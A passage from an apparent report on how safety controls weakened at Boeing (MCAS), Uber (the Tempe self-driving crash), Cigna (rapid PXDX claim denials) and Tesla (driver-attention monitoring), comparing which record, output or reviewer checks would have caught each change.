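The 0.6-degree limit had been a safeguard, because pilots can correct a small unwanted movement more easily than a large one. Another safeguard disappeared on 30 March 2016. A few hours after Boeing's senior managers approved the redesign, the 737's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did. Boeing was relying on pilots to correct MCAS's errors, but their manual no longer mentioned MCAS.

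The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety and hazard assessments as MCAS changed, and had not identified how the changes might add to the crew's workload. The panel also found that the rule for modified aircraft, which lets a manufacturer leave unaffected areas of an old design unassessed, worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects.

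The FAA was poorly placed to notice the gap. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had at first kept approval of one of the safety analyses that covered MCAS, but in December it accepted Boeing's latest version and delegated further approval of that document too. The agency received information about MCAS in fragments that went to separate groups. None of the certification's 88 issue papers, which describe particular features, was specifically about MCAS.

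People inside Boeing had more of the evidence. In a 2012 simulator session, before the redesign made MCAS stronger, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing wrote the finding into its MCAS requirements in 2015 and repeated it in later versions, but never gave it to the FAA. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016 another engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the plane badly out of trim. Boeing did not pass these concerns on to the FAA, and no specific rule required it to.

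In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa. In both cases a sensor supplied false readings. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots struggled for control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The investigations differ on how much of this was concealment. According to the House committee, Boeing employees agreed in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". The US transportation department's inspector general faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents on the changes to MCAS, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). In 2021 the inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed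 the established process, but that weaknesses in it had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS, according to the news site HSToday.

Boeing denies that it hid the system. It told the committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version during test flights. It also said its experts had considered a faulty sensor and concluded that crews could manage one with well-understood techniques. After the 2021 report, Boeing said it had cooperated extensively and had "made meaningful improvements", The Columbian reported.

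The committee accepts that some of Boeing's communications mentioned the wider speed range. But telling some officials about a change does not replace revising the safety assessment that all of them rely on. The FAA's (2022) summary of its review of the plane's return to service included among its safety issues the single sensor, the repeated commands, MCAS's power over the stabiliser and the crew's ability to recognise the problem. All four were visible in Boeing's own records before certification.

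### Uber: one operator instead of two

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the car by installing its own driving system in a Volvo.

No authority had assessed the safety of this arrangement. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests, so the only baseline was the company's own. Uber knew its software was unfinished and would make mistakes. It assumed a trained operator in the driver's seat would watch the road and take over when necessary.

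Uber had weakened that arrangement by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one. It also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, without fully replacing them. Uber's system would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and Uber relied on the operator to do that.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds:

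| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent and relies on the operator |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | She starts to steer |

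The system first detected Herzberg when the car was roughly 100 metres away, travelling at about 45 miles an hour. Over the next few seconds it reclassified her as an unknown object and as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. According to the investigation, quoted in Fortune (2019), the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

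Volvo's emergency braking would have been an independent check on software that misread the scene. The second operator had also provided redundancy. Uber had installed a tablet that made the system simpler to monitor, but the NTSB found that removing the second operator still increased the demands on the one who remained. The second operator may also have been an implicit control, since few people would watch a television show at the wheel with a co-worker beside them.

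The only remaining safeguard was the operator's attention, which is a weak safeguard when a person has little to do for long periods. She looked away repeatedly throughout the trip. The NTSB describes such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop watching a system closely because they trust it. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

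Uber was in the best position to notice the decline. Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, so supervisors could check afterwards whether operators had followed the rules, but they rarely checked. Watching a small random sample of recordings every week would have taken little effort and could have shown how many operators were using their phones. Arizona could have required a plan for inattentive operators before it allowed testing, but it did not ask for one.

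The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

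Naming the operator first is defensible, because she broke a clear duty. But an organisation that designs a job around constant attention should expect lapses and plan for them. The board itself found that Uber had neither adequately recognised the risk of complacency nor developed effective measures against it.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, monitored operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The new software would fix the failure in this crash, but the second operator and the attention monitoring matter more for errors that nobody has anticipated.

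### Cigna: a doctor's signature in about a second

Many US states require a doctor employed by a health insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and apply medical expertise, according to a 2023 ProPublica investigation of the insurer Cigna by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong.

ProPublica reported that a Cigna system called PXDX let the company's doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a single month, according to an extract in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*.

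At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At four minutes each, the same denials would have taken 20,000 hours, the equivalent of about 60 doctors working full time for the two months. The medical director with 60,000 denials in one month would have needed 4,000 hours, but a month has at most 744. At the reported pace, these doctors could not have reviewed the cases individually, however quickly they read.

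A doctor still signed every denial, so the declared control remained on paper. But the reported system removed an implicit control, which was the need to open a file before rejecting a claim. That work limits how many claims the insurer can reject in a day and gives the doctor a chance to notice something that the codes on the form do not show. A benefits office would lose the same safeguard if version 2 of its assistant added a button for accepting a whole list of recommended refusals at once.

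Patients could hardly have discovered this, because each received one unexpected bill and could not know how long the doctor had spent on the claim. A regulator who checked only for a doctor's signature would have found one. Cigna had the timing data and could have compared it with how long a review takes. A former official who helped develop the system told ProPublica that the team had thought it might fall into a legal grey area, but the legal department had approved it. Cigna had by then used the system for more than a decade, and insurance executives said that other insurers had similar systems.

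Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. Faster payment is a good reason to automate approvals, which patients have no need to appeal, but it does not explain why a doctor should spend no more than a second on denying a claim on medical grounds.

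However, the average does not show how many denials were wrong. If PXDX's rules were accurate, a careful doctor might have rejected most of the same claims. To find out, an independent doctor would have to review a random sample of the denied claims in full. Even a low error rate would not settle the legal question, because a duty to review a claim applies before anyone knows whether the denial is right.

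A later ProPublica investigation also found pressure on reviews outside PXDX. In early 2022, Cigna's internal dashboards listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. Day, a former employee, recalled medical directors objecting that they could not review such cases properly in four minutes, according to the text republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance.

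There is no accident report on Cigna comparable to those on Boeing and Uber. Two members of its health plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. They allege that it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, The Hospitalist reported. It is unclear whether the case has reached a final outcome.

### Tesla: software updates that change how cars check their drivers

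American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve driving software before customers use it. The agency can seek a recall if it later finds a safety defect. Tesla sells two driving systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Autopilot mainly controls speed and keeps the car in its lane, while Full Self-Driving is more capable. Both rely on an attentive driver to supervise them, despite the name Full Self-Driving.

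The car monitors its driver. Originally, it sensed whether the driver's hands moved the steering wheel and sounded an alert if they did not. Because software runs this check, Tesla can change it overnight in cars people already own.

In January 2023, NHTSA looked into Tesla's plan to stop alerting some drivers to keep their hands on the wheel while using Full Self-Driving. A Twitter user had suggested dropping the alerts for people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with the system, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had agreed and said that an update was coming (Bishop, 2023, *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*).

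The idea treats experience as evidence that a driver is careful. Drivers who use the software for a long time may learn where it makes mistakes, but they may also come to trust it. The code reviewers approved more of the AI's work as they gained experience, which is a reason not to assume that the first effect is stronger. Before removing the alerts, Tesla would have needed to compare how quickly new and experienced drivers respond when the car does something wrong.

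In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to tighten the monitoring, after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks might not prevent misuse. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but sent out an update with more alerts to keep drivers attentive. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had worked. It noted that part of the remedy required the owner's consent and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

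Also in 2024, Tesla made an in-car camera the main check on drivers' attention during Full Self-Driving. Unlike a steering sensor, a camera can detect a driver looking at a phone with one hand on the wheel. But a driver can face the road without paying attention to it, so the camera is better evidence of where drivers look than of how quickly they would take over.

NHTSA has also investigated how the software drives:

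| Opened | Subject | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Crashes in poor visibility | 4 crashes; about 2.4 million cars covered |
| October 2025 | Traffic violations, such as running red lights | 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 people injured; 2.88 million cars covered |
| June 2026 | A Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas | 1 person killed |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from a Xinhua news agency story that Sina republished as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). When Xinhua reported the 2025 investigation, Tesla had not commented on it but had updated the software that week. Tesla stated on its website that the functions then available still needed a person to monitor them.

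If a supervised car runs a red light, the software has made an error and the driver has either missed it or had too little time to correct it. Investigators can't tell which from the number of incidents alone. They would also need to know where the driver was looking and how long the error was visible before the crash.

The Texas crash is one of nearly 50 involving Teslas and driver assistance systems that NHTSA has selected for special investigations since 2016 (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). Opening an investigation does not establish that the software was at fault. In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026). Better attention alerts might have made no difference in a case like that.

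Tesla is most likely to notice when drivers across its fleet are paying less attention, because it writes the monitoring software and decides what the software records. Drivers are poor judges of their own attention because becoming less attentive rarely feels risky. NHTSA learns mainly from complaints and crashes, too late to protect the people in those crashes.

In September 2026, a Democratic House member called on the agency to act against misuse of both systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). If people can sleep while the car drives, neither the steering sensor nor the camera reliably keeps them attentive. But a few such cases would not show how common the problem is among millions of cars, and there is still no official measurement of how each update has changed drivers' attention.

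### Which check would have caught each change

For each lost control, the table shows whether comparing records, testing the system's outputs or testing its human reviewers would have revealed the loss. Uber had no official approval, so the baseline is its own original arrangement.

| Control | Record comparison | Output test | Reviewer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Declared control changed** | | | |
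| Boeing: 0.6-degree limit on MCAS | Yes | Yes, with a faulty sensor | Partly, by timing pilots' reactions |
| Uber: Volvo's emergency braking | Yes | Yes, with a dummy crossing the road | No |
| Uber: second operator | Yes, if the record covers staffing | No | Yes, by comparing one operator with two |
| Tesla: alerts to the driver | Yes, if the record covers alert settings | Yes, with a test driver who looks away | Partly, by measuring attention after an update |
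| **Implicit control faded** | | | |
| Uber: the operator's attention | No | No | Yes, from the camera recordings |
| Cigna: opening the file before a denial | Only if the record lists this step | No, though it could find wrong denials | Yes, from review times and planted errors |
| Tesla: the driver's attention | No | No | Yes, by measuring responses to errors |

Boeing is the clearest example of where comparing records could have helped. Its July 2015 MCAS requirements set the limit at 0.6 degrees, and the 30 March 2016 version set it at 2.5. A program that compared the two would have flagged the difference immediately. The alert would have been useful only if it went to the FAA staff responsible for the safety assessment and a rule made the old assessment invalid until Boeing revised it.

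An output test would have had to cover less obvious situations. With working sensors, the stronger MCAS could perform as Boeing intended. To reveal the danger, a test had to combine a false sensor reading with repeated activation and a crew that did not know what was happening. Uber's tests likewise needed to include a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. People who design a system tend to test the situations they designed it for, so somebody else should choose some of the tests.

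Uber and Cigna already had much of the data a reviewer test would collect. Uber had recordings of its operators but rarely looked at them. Cigna had the times its doctors took, and its managers could have calculated that a doctor with 60,000 denials a month was not reading the files. Boeing had also timed a pilot's reaction and written down that the result was catastrophic. More measurement would have helped these companies only if the results had gone to someone with the authority to stop the road tests, the denials or the plane's certification.
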